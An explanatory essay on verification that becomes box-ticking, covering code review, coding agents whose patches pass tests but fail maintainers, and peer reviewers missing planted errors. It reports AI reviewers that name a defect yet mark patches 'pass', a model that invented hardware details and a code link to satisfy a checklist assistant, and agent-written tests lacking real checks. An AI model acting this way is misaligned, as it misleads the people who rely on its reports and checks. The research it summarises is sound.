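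The Meta sample leaves out review comments that code authors ignored, and they may ignore remarks about style more often than reports of bugs. That can't fully explain the difference between the studies, because Beller and colleagues also counted only what code authors changed. The studies also use different categories. Meta's leading theme includes preventing bugs as well as fixing them, while about 30% of the changes Beller and colleagues counted were to names and to comments in the code. The 75% figure held in several settings, but it describes those projects and ways of counting rather than a fixed habit of reviewers.

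### Reading the tests first

If reviewers overlook behaviour because of where they start reading, a different order might help. Tests spell out what code should do, so some programmers recommend reading them before the *production code*, the part that users run. Spadini, Palomba and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Driven Code Review*, studied this approach with 93 developers, who completed 154 reviews of two changes to a small open-source project. The changes contained bugs and maintainability problems, most of them planted by the researchers. The researchers randomly assigned each review to show the tests first, the production code first, or the production code alone.

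Developers who saw the tests first found the same proportion of bugs in the production code as the others, so the new order did not help them catch more of the bugs that users would meet. They found more bugs in the tests but fewer maintainability problems, such as poor readability, in the production code. Finding bugs in tests is still worthwhile, because a faulty test might miss a later mistake.

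The result also counts against the simple remedy of telling reviewers to stop fussing over style. These reviewers reported fewer style problems but caught no more production bugs. However, the seeded bugs included slips such as a wrong boundary check, which a careful reader can often spot in the diff. The experiment is weaker evidence about errors like the checkout crash, where the reviewer has to look at other code.

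### Approvals without comment

AI coding tools have greatly increased the amount of code waiting for review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The company had met that goal by April 2026. Total pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the average reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

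| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Nearly all the lost human review was the kind that left a comment. The typical reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month but roughly doubled their silent approvals. Nobody can tell afterwards whether a silent approval followed an hour of careful reading or a glance at the title.

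These conditions could lead reviewers to miss more bugs. Kononenko and colleagues found that Mozilla reviewers missed bugs more often when they had longer queues or larger patches to review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Yet the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and authors were not noticeably more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it is weaker evidence against unnoticed defects, since developers reverse a change only after somebody notices a problem.

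Reviewers also scrutinised AI-written code rather than simply approving it. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging.

Data from public projects are harder to interpret. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the rate for human-written ones. But in 40.1% of cases, only the developer who had requested the agent's work examined it. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

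### AI reviewers that name the defect and approve the patch

Many teams now use an AI reviewer to cover the shortfall, but its comments may also be skewed. At Meta, Maddila and colleagues found that 30.8% of the existing AI reviewer's comments concerned best practices and standards, compared with 7.2% of human comments. Only 2.0% of the AI's comments concerned security, compared with 19.1% of the human ones. The comparison favours the human reviewers because their sample contained only comments that code authors had acted on, while the AI sample included ignored ones.

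Other AI reviewers tend to comment more on behaviour, so a preference for easy remarks about style is not inherent to AI review. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) classed 75.9% of comments from CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer, as functional, though developers rejected more than half of these. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) found that four AI tools raised design, documentation and maintainability substantially less often than human reviewers did.

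Reviewers who look at behaviour can still reach the wrong verdict. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three of Anthropic's models (Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5) review 90 agent-written patches to Django, a framework for building websites. All the patches had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but stricter tests and a recheck by the researchers marked 55 as wrong. The models could run the program and read all of its code, not just the diff.

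The AI reviewers accepted between 45% and 78% of the wrong patches and rejected between 6% and 20% of the correct ones, depending on the model and its effort setting. Opus at high effort accepted the fewest wrong patches. Shen and colleagues estimate that one in six Django patches that pass the ordinary tests is wrong. At that rate, a patch approved by Opus at high effort has an 8.8% chance of being wrong, down from 16.7% before review.

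In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the feedback described the defect that made it wrong. This failure differs from substitution because the AI reviewer had examined the behaviour and found the problem, but still marked the patch "pass". A system that merges every patch marked "pass" would miss the mistake, which a person reading the feedback could catch.

Some of those verdicts may have been right. The stricter tests came from the official fix for each problem, and they sometimes required more than the original bug report did. A Claude model later judged that the report did not require the tested behaviour for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, and clearly required it for only 6. Nobody has settled how many of the acceptances were real errors.

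One pattern does resemble substitution. Opus had apparently seen many of the official fixes in training, and it drew on its memory of them in some reviews. In those reviews it accepted 71% of the wrong patches, compared with 46% in the others. Shen and colleagues suggest that it may have approved patches because they looked like the fix it remembered, without properly checking them against the bug report. The difference could also be explained if the problems in those reviews were harder.

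AI reviewers did worse still on text that no test can check. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied 2,870 pull requests that changed the written instructions coding agents follow, such as which commands to run. In 71.9% of them, those instructions received no substantive review. Completeness or factual correctness accounted for 24.6% of the concerns human reviewers raised but only 5.4% of those AI reviewers raised. Surface structure accounted for 2.8% of the human concerns and 19.0% of the AI ones. When Yang and colleagues ran three AI reviewers on the same changes, the reviewers found at most 3.9% of the concerns that people had raised.

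### Pointing reviewers to the risky lines

Maddila and colleagues built ARCTIC, a system to direct attention to the parts of a change that matter most. It works in three steps, which they call intent, drift and spotlight.

1. A language model infers what the developer wanted from the conversation with the coding agent, the change's description and any linked documents. It does not see the code, which might lead it to mistake what the agent did for what the developer asked.
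2. Another model call describes what the diff does without seeing that description. The system compares the two accounts and gives the change a drift score from 0 (the code matches the intent) to 100.
3. The spotlight step proposes regions of the diff that deserve scrutiny. A second pass discards weak candidates, and the reviewer sees the few most severe ones with reasons. This step favours correctness, security and performance over style.

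The drift score is a more direct check than style remarks on the claim that matters, which is that the code does what was asked. Developers who saw the score reduced their drift by 5.76 points more between versions than developers who didn't. But those who saw it had chosen to use the new interface, so they may have been more careful to begin with.

Finding the risky lines was much harder. Of 208 changes with known problems, spotlight correctly flagged 58% as needing a comment, compared with 24% for Meta's existing AI reviewer. But one of its top five findings identified a real defect in only 9.8% of the 208 changes, against 3.0% for the older tool. A reviewer who read only the highlighted regions would usually miss the known problem.

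Meta also uses these signals to decide which changes need a human reviewer. When drift is low and spotlight highlights nothing, authors can review and merge their own changes without waiting for another reviewer. A clean ARCTIC result then becomes another checkable attribute, and spotlight missed about four in ten of the problem changes in the benchmark. Maddila and colleagues report no defects traced to self-reviewed changes so far, but developers reversed 0.33% of them, about twice the 0.17% rate for ordinary changes.

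## Programmers who accept a coding agent's work because the tests pass

A programmer using a coding agent describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent writes, runs and revises the code until it seems to work. Agarwal and colleagues found that in public projects, often nobody else looks at the result. The programmer can usually run some tests, each of which checks whether the code gives the expected result on a chosen input. It is easy to confirm that a test passes, but whether the code does what the programmer asked also depends on inputs that nobody thought to test.

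Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which even experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests, which check small pieces of a program. The developers also treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

### An experiment with silent defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks each with a coding agent. Most participants rated themselves as intermediate programmers. They could read and edit the agent's code, run it on their own inputs and ask the agent questions. Before they submitted each task, their code had to pass a set of checks whose contents they could not see. The researchers told participants in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee that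 the code met every requirement.

The researchers controlled the agent's code, which was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others, it had an obvious error that made the checks fail, with a comment pointing out the problem. In the last two, it had a silent defect that broke a less obvious requirement or appeared only on an unusual input. Participants did one task of each kind, saw how their three solutions had performed, and then did three more.

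One task was to write a function that totals each member's charges by adding approved charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancelled charges. The faulty version ignored both refunds and cancelled charges. The table uses invented amounts to compare three tests of this version.

| Test | Correct total | Faulty code's total | Exposes the bug? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An approved charge of $40 | $40 | $40 | No |
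| An approved charge of $40 and a cancelled charge of $15 | $40 | $40 | No |
| An approved charge of $40 and a refund of $40 | $0 | $40 | Yes |

A programmer who reruns the example supplied with the task will probably see a correct total and learn nothing. Someone who tests a cancelled charge has read the requirements and thought about how the code might fail, but the result is the same with or without the refund bug. Of the three tests, only the one with a refund would reveal the bug. The programmer could also find it by reading the code and noticing how it handles refunds.

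### Where the checking stopped

Dissanayake and colleagues traced what participants did in the 71 silent-defect cases with a usable result.

| Stage reached | First round (36 cases) | Second round (35 cases) | Total (71 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required checks | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 15 | 20 | 35 |
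| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Fixed it after these steps | 9 | 17 | 26 |
| Fixed it by any route | 10 | 18 | 28 |

Participants relied on the required checks alone in only six cases. In 23 others they went further but did only generic checking, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to "check" its code. In five more they examined a plausible risk unrelated to the defect. In another five they produced output that exposed the bug but did not realise what it meant, and in four they recognised the bug but did not fix it. All 43 of these defects remained. Participants fixed two other defects outside this sequence, at least one of them by reading the code.

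Many participants knew that passing the required check was not enough, but the second check they added was no better at revealing errors. One copied the instructions to the agent and asked it to handle edge cases (unusual inputs that code often gets wrong). Another had the agent write tests and then ran them. Such tests can catch errors, but an agent that has misunderstood refunds may write tests with the same misunderstanding. A participant who succeeded had noticed that the supplied example never tested the requirement that the code ignore capitalization. "When I tested that requirement myself, it failed," the participant said.

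The defects varied greatly in difficulty.

| Task | Silent defect | Cases fixed | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Drops members who attend more than one class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Report each machine's latest status | Keeps the first reading listed, even if it is older | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
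| Put a waiting list in order | Keeps a member's first listed request, even if another was earlier | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Separates "HIIT" and "hiit" again while sorting | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Total charges and refunds | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The requirements for the billing task mention refunds, which suggests testing them. To catch the error in class times, a participant had to think of one class ending at 11:00 and another starting at 11:00 in the same room. The overall rate of 28 in 71, or 39%, depends heavily on which bugs the researchers planted, so it is not a general estimate of how often programmers catch agents' mistakes.

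### Confidence, time and practice

After each task, participants rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements. They gave a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where the defect remained. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, at 4.30 against 4.12 in the first round and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second. Box-tickers know that they have left the question open, so these ratings suggest that most cases were substitution, in which people believe they have answered it. There was also some deliberate corner-cutting, with one participant saying that the tasks felt low stakes and did not seem worth much effort.

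Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the cases where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Part of the difference may be time spent fixing the bug after finding it. Spending longer did not guarantee success. Participants averaged 8.7 minutes on the class-times task, which only one of them got right, and 6.1 minutes on billing, where nine did.

A manager would find it hard to judge the quality of this checking from activity logs. Typing speed and cursor movement did not distinguish cases where participants fixed the defect from cases where they missed it. Participants who fixed a defect spent more of their time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative than their confidence. Sixteen participants fixed one of their two silent defects and missed the other,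 and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed, although finding the bug may itself have made them feel more thorough.

Programming experience helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

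Participants fixed 27.8% of defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second, although they were no more likely to check beyond the required pass. They looked in the right place more often, and when they had evidence that revealed a defect, they recognised it in 19 of 20 cases, up from 11 of 15 in the first round. After allowing for differences between tasks, the improvements in recognising and fixing defects were statistically significant, but those at the earlier stages were not.

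Seeing the first-round results may have caused some of this improvement. One participant, who had expected to pass all three tasks, began to suspect a trap after learning that one had failed. Everyone received the same feedback, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of feedback from that of practice. Programmers at work rarely learn so soon that code they accepted was wrong.

A visible failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failing checks, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This is suggestive at best, because those 11 cases came from six people. Overall, participants caught silent defects about as often before a visible failure as after one.

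### What maintainers would merge

That experiment used short programs with planted bugs. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study of real software that compared automated test results with the judgement of *maintainers*, the developers who decide what goes into an open-source project.

METR took its tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 reported problems from open-source Python projects. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each problem comes with two sets of tests that the AI model does not see. One set fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, and the other checks that the fix has not broken anything else.

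Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests, and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human-written patches, so some of their rejections of AI patches must also reflect strictness or inconsistency. To adjust for this, METR divided the acceptance rates for AI patches by 0.68.

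METR's results imply that, on average, a model's patches pass the tests on roughly 58% of problems and maintainers accept its patches on roughly 23%. Dividing the acceptance rate by 0.68 adjusts it to about 34%, which cuts the gap between the two rates from 35 percentage points to 24. METR concluded that, even after the adjustment, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

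The 24-point figure is less precise than it looks, because METR's margin of error does not include the uncertainty in the 68%, which is based on only 47 patches. By a standard approximation, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the gap in the example between 16 and 30 points.

The gap also covers more than broken code. METR sorted the maintainers' main reasons for rejection into three groups, apart from a few it could not classify:

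- The patch did not solve the problem or had bugs of its own.
- It broke other code.
- Its quality was poor, for example because it was too long or ignored the project's conventions.

The first two reasons concern whether the code does what was asked. The third concerns whether the project should adopt it, which reviewers often care about too but tests of behaviour were not designed to check. A rejection for poor style is therefore not evidence of a silent defect. Shen and colleagues counted only wrong behaviour, and their estimate for Django patches, one in six, is much lower than METR's estimate of half.

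But some of the rejected patches had more than small flaws. METR also applied a looser standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being ready to merge. The models' scores were again about half of what the tests suggested.

The mix of reasons for rejecting patches changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without solving the problem. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mainly in code quality.

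The difference matters to anyone who uses test scores to forecast what AI can do. METR estimated the length of task, measured by how long it would take a human, that Claude 4.5 Sonnet has a 50% chance of completing. The estimate was about 50 minutes when success was judged by tests and about 8 minutes when it was judged by maintainers. Few of the benchmark's tasks are very short or very long, so both estimates are rough.

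METR did not conclude that the agents could not write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor can respond to a reviewer's comments, and better instructions might have fixed many of the quality problems. The maintainers worked without their usual automated tools, on old problems from a single benchmark. METR found only weak evidence that maintainers' acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores. The newest model in the study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, dates from 2025.

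### Newer models and better tests

No one appears to have repeated METR's study on newer models. The nearest evidence comes from Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) cite METR's findings as a reason for building a benchmark around what maintainers would merge. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks and grading criteria for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are "blockers", which a patch must satisfy to receive any score. Tests, scripts and a language model apply the criteria.

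One task asked for a new function that would print every warning in a program. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and printed the others directly. Users would see the same text either way, so a test of the output would pass. But if someone later changed where the function sent its warnings, only the first line would go to the new place. The maintainer had classed this problem as a blocker.

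Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) uses larger tasks and stricter criteria. Some criteria cover requirements that an agent should infer. If a bug report describes an error in one part of the program and the same error exists in a similar part, a thorough agent will fix both. Tests based on the report would pass even if the agent fixed only the reported error. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, the two highest scores among the eight models that Cognition compared on both the old and new versions.

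Those scores suggest that newer models still often fall short of what maintainers want. They can't be compared directly with METR's figures, because the tasks are deliberately hard and the score is a weighted average rather than the share of test-passing patches that a maintainer would reject. Cognition also has a commercial interest in how people measure coding agents.

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI audited 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that one of its models often failed, and found that 59.4% had serious flaws. Many of the tests required a particular implementation, such as a function name that the problem description never mentioned. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. In a small check of that assumption, it found a wrongly rejected patch for only one of 27 problems. If such errors are more common than the check suggests, the true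 gap is smaller than METR reported.

OpenAI also found that every leading model it examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem descriptions, so a model might pass by remembering an answer. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-Bench Pro. Leading models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and it withdrew the recommendation. Some tests were too strict, while others covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix could pass. Experienced engineers chose weak coverage as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in a review that relied mainly on AI agents.

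### Tests written by the agent

Outside benchmarks, the agent often writes the tests as well as the code. In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik (2026) examined 86,156 changes to test files in pull requests from five coding agents. Banik looked for the check that decides whether a result is right, such as a line requiring the total to be zero, and found it weak or missing in 80.2% of the changes. A test without this check may pass as long as the program doesn't crash. Banik classified the test code by its form, which is a rougher guide than planting bugs and seeing whether the tests catch them.

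Even a proper test can check the wrong claim. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied agents' attempts to make software faster. The agents changed tests in more than a third of these fixes, but only one fix in nine included a test of performance. When the researchers ran tests from merged fixes on the original code, they also passed in most cases. A test that only checks that a search returns the right results will pass whether the search takes a second or a minute.

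Lu and colleagues use the same idea to grade agents' tests. They run the tests on the code from before the fix and require them to fail. This check is quick, requires no judgement and catches tests that would pass without the fix, but it does not establish that the fix is complete. In the billing task, a test of an ordinary approved charge would fail before the function existed and pass afterwards, but it would not check refunds.

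Asking programmers to read the agent's checks may not be enough either. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) showed 86 Python programmers AI-generated statements about how a piece of code should behave. The programmers judged 74% of the correct statements accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Plain-English explanations gave no overall benefit.

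### After the merge

Data from real projects are less worrying than the experimental results. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers before and after agents arrived in their projects. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, which is consistent with complacency about automation, but so did the reviews of 228 developers in projects without agents, so agents may not have caused the changes. Testing improved slightly among the developers who worked with agents.

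*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) tracked 6,774 merged agent pull requests to see whether they later needed fixing. The odds of a confirmed follow-up fix were 1.62 times those for human-written pull requests in the same projects. When merged, the agent pull requests that later needed a fix looked nearly the same as those that did not. The clearest warning sign was the number of commits (saved sets of changes) the original work took. A study by He and colleagues found no noticeable difference of this kind between agent and human pull requests at the company they studied, so the size of the problem may vary from place to place.

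## Peer reviewers who miss errors that overturn a paper's conclusion

Scientists who review each other's papers usually have only the authors' written account of the work, whereas a programmer checking an agent's code can run it. A journal or conference sends the manuscript to about three researchers in the field, who return comments and recommend accepting it, rejecting it or asking for changes. An editor or committee then decides. In a paper that reports a drug trial, the claim that matters is the conclusion that the drug works.

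Reviewers can answer many questions from the manuscript alone. They can see whether the authors describe how they chose their patients, whether an obvious comparison is missing and whether the paper follows the journal's format. They can look up the references. They can also recalculate some statistics from other numbers on the page, though few seem to. *The present and future of peer review* (2025) cites a finding that psychology journals reported 18% of statistical results incorrectly.

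Reviewers can't tell from the manuscript whether the patients existed, or whether the authors tried ten analyses and reported the one that worked. They can only partly judge whether the analysis supports the conclusion. A reviewer who knows statistics may spot an unfair comparison in the methods section, but finding a mistake in the code behind it would require the data, the code and a lot of time. Most reviewers are unpaid, and Publons, a company that kept records of peer reviews, estimated in 2018 that a typical review took about five hours.

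### Planted errors

Medical journals have planted errors in manuscripts to measure what reviewers miss. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, had accepted but not yet published, and added eight weaknesses in its method, analysis and interpretation. They sent it to 420 reviewers and received 221 reports. The average reviewer commented on two of the eight weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor requiring reviewers to sign their reports helped. One group did not know it was in a study, and its results were not significantly different, so the low score probably wasn't due to reviewers taking less care because they knew it was an experiment.

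For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt and colleagues wrote up an invented trial in which the drug propranolol relieved migraine. The manuscript contained 10 major and 13 minor errors. Of the 203 people who reviewed it for *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, 68% did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions. The table groups the 199 reviewers who made a clear recommendation.

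| Recommendation | Reviewers | Major errors found | Minor errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 15 | 17.3% | 11.8% |
| Revise | 67 | 29.6% | 22.0% |
| Reject | 117 | 39.1% | 25.2% |

The largest of these experiments also tested whether training helps. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) randomly assigned 607 *BMJ* reviewers to a one-day workshop, a self-teaching package or no training. Each reviewer was due to assess three reports of randomised trials, one before the training and two after. Every report contained nine major and five minor planted errors.

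In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), the same team reported that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, a flaw in how the trial assigned patients to treatments. They were particularly likely to miss errors about the study's context.

Training helped reviewers find slightly more errors, but only for a while. On the second paper, untrained reviewers found an average of 2.13 major errors, compared with 2.96 for those who had attended the workshop and 3.14 for those who had used the package. By the third paper, about six months after the training, the advantage was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Reviewers who had used the package were still more likely to recommend rejecting that paper (91%, compared with 74% of untrained reviewers).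 Because all three papers deserved rejection, the experiment can't show whether these reviewers had become better at judging papers or merely stricter.

### Lack of time, lack of expertise or substitution

A reviewer who lists only a few errors may have stopped looking after finding enough to reject the paper, rather than missed the others. A reviewer in one of the *BMJ* experiments described doing this in a letter to *Times Higher Education*. The reviewer had told the editors that the paper would probably never be publishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if they wanted a fuller report.

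Stopping early cannot explain why reviewers who thought the paper could be published missed errors. In Baxt's experiment, those who recommended acceptance found the fewest errors. In the *BMJ* trial, more than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had noticed the biased randomisation, but fewer than 40% of the others had.

Those reviewers do not seem to have checked easier things instead. Baxt's reviewers reported a smaller share of the minor errors than of the major ones, although some may have noticed minor errors and not bothered to mention them. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. *Do reviewers and editors detect inadequate descriptions of treatments?* examined trials published in the *BMJ* and found that 57% of the papers did not describe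 the treatment well enough for anyone to repeat it. Reviewers and editors had missed most of these gaps, which they could have found by reading the manuscript.

Lack of time and attention explains this pattern better than a preference for what is easy to check. Expertise also matters, since the test papers in the *BMJ* trial were outside many reviewers' fields, and earlier research had linked long training in statistics and epidemiology with better reviews. But biased randomisation is a basic flaw, and every reviewer had agreed to assess a randomised trial.

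Substitution may still occur when a reviewer sees nothing badly wrong and decides that the conclusion holds. The experiments can't settle this, because they recorded what reviewers wrote, not what they believed. Readers can make the same inference with less justification, since they know that a paper passed peer review but usually know nothing about what the reviewers looked at.

### Badges for sharing data

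Some journals have given readers more specific signals. In 2014, *Psychological Science* began awarding a badge to articles whose authors had put their data online. *Badges to Acknowledge Open Practices* (2016) reports that the share of the journal's articles with open data rose from under 3% to 39% by the first half of 2015. Data were also more likely to be available, correct and complete when the article had a badge.

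To receive an open data badge, authors had to certify that an independent researcher could reproduce their results from what they had shared. Hardwicke, Bohn and colleagues (2021), in *Analytic reproducibility in articles receiving open data badges*, tested this for 25 articles by repeating the original analysis on the original data. They checked 789 numbers, taken from a few paragraphs of each article. In nine articles, every checked number came out within 10% of the published value, and the same was true of six more after their authors supplied missing details. The other ten were not fully reproducible, usually because the article did not explain the analysis clearly.

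The remaining discrepancies did not appear to change any article's conclusions. But Hardwicke and colleagues chose articles with usable data and fairly simple analyses, so other articles with badges may be harder to reproduce. When twelve researchers tried to reproduce the 14 empirical articles in the journal's April 2019 issue, they rated one as exactly reproducible and three as essentially reproducible.

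Even if every recalculation had succeeded, the papers' conclusions could still be wrong. Hardwicke's team repeated each paper's analysis as written, including any part that looked wrong, because trying alternatives was outside the study's scope. A badge means the data are available, and a successful recalculation means the numbers follow from the data, but a badly chosen analysis can pass both checks.

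The recalculations took a median of seven hours each, longer than a typical review of a whole paper. Under *Psychological Science*'s guidelines, specialist editors now check reproducibility as a separate step, after the journal has conditionally accepted an article. The journal's *Call for Volunteers* invites researchers to join a network that helps with these checks.

### Checklists that authors fill in

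NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, requires authors to complete a checklist about their own paper. The 2024 version had 15 questions. Some covered details that are easy to check, such as whether the paper states what computers the authors used. Others were much harder to check, such as whether every proof is complete and correct. Authors answered "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and justified each answer.

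Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024), in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, let authors test their checklist answers on an assistant built on GPT-4, which compared each answer with the paper's text. Over 70% of the authors who completed a survey afterwards found the assistant useful. Of the 35 who described changes they would make, 14 planned to improve their justifications and 6 planned to add details about experiments, data or computing. When authors submitted a paper to the assistant twice, over half of the justifications they changed more than doubled in length.

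To test what would happen if a conference used such an assistant to police authors, the researchers then had another model rewrite the justifications for all 234 submissions, using the assistant's feedback, without changing the papers. After three rounds, scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. The rewriting model had invented a description of hardware and a web address for code, and the assistant accepted both. GPT-4 is an old model, and a newer one might catch such inventions by comparing them with the paper or following the link. This assistant could not reliably make that comparison, and it did not open links.

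Checklists for reviewers have a slightly better record. *Editorial peer review for improving the quality of reports of biomedical studies*, a systematic review of 28 studies, found some support for them, but in only two studies. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes a later trial in which an extra review against reporting guidelines may have brought small improvements.

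### References that do not exist

Reviewers often don't look up a paper's references, though checking one takes only a minute or two. GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI-written text, scanned 4,841 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025 and confirmed 100 invented citations in 51 of them. At least three reviewers had assessed each paper. Some of the citations blended several real papers, and others had made-up authors, titles or journals (Fortune, 2026). *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) identified about 300 papers with invented references at conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

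According to a statement by ACL, reviewers found many non-existent references in submissions to its 2026 conference, and the organisers rejected those papers. But final checks still found over 100 accepted papers that cited literature that didn't exist.

Software can do this check well. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) recommends four steps:

1. Search for the cited work to confirm that it exists.
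2. Compare its authors, title and place of publication with the reference.
3. Confirm that any link or identifier leads to that work.
4. Send suspicious cases to a person.

A reference can pass the first three steps and still not support the sentence that cites it, so someone has to read the cited paper to check. NeurIPS correctly told Fortune that papers with incorrect references did not necessarily have invalid content. But an invented reference is still a reason to check the rest of the paper more closely, since the authors evidently did not read what they cited. Once authors can run the same software before submitting, a clean list of references will be little evidence that they were careful elsewhere.

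### What AI reviewers notice

AI reviewers can read every file that comes with a paper, which should ease the shortage of time. They focus on different things than human reviewers do, though not simply on easier ones. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared reviews of 300 submissions to ICLR, another AI conference. The AI reviewers complained more often about missing comparisons with existing methods, while the human reviewers emphasized computing costs more. *Mind the Blind Spots* (2025) found that older models largely neglected novelty when listing a paper's weaknesses. To judge novelty, a reviewer has to know what others have already done.

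An AI review can also look more careful than it is. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), an OpenAI model referred to specific figures, tables and sections far more often than human reviewers did, which an editor might take as a sign of close reading. But the models as a group also rated papers higher than people did, and Meta's Llama used phrases such as "highly recommend" in 47 of 50 reviews.

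The best evidence on the quality of the criticisms comes from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), in which 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by enough evidence.

| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that met all three standards |
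|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer but raised more points that mattered. They could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviews averaged nearly nine, so leaving out weaker points may have improved the AI results. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on how much it mattered only 60% of the time.

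Some of the AI reviewers' best work was on checks that people lack the time to do. They read the authors' code and found bugs and places where it did not match the paper. One of the scientists was impressed and admitted to not checking code regularly because it takes so long. The AI reviewers also tended to demand more than is normal in a field, and sometimes said that something was missing when it was there. Claude complained that a study of air pollution had not corrected a known bias in climate models, but the paper described the correction over several lines.

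An AI review that finds no problems is weak evidence that a paper is sound. On a benchmark that Kim and colleagues built from the same study, 94% of the criticisms from a newer model, GPT-5.4, met all three standards, but the model raised only 27% of the valid criticisms that human reviewers had made. One human reviewer raises about the same share of another's points, 26%. Adding AI reviewers helps less than adding people, because AI reviewers repeat each other much more than people do.

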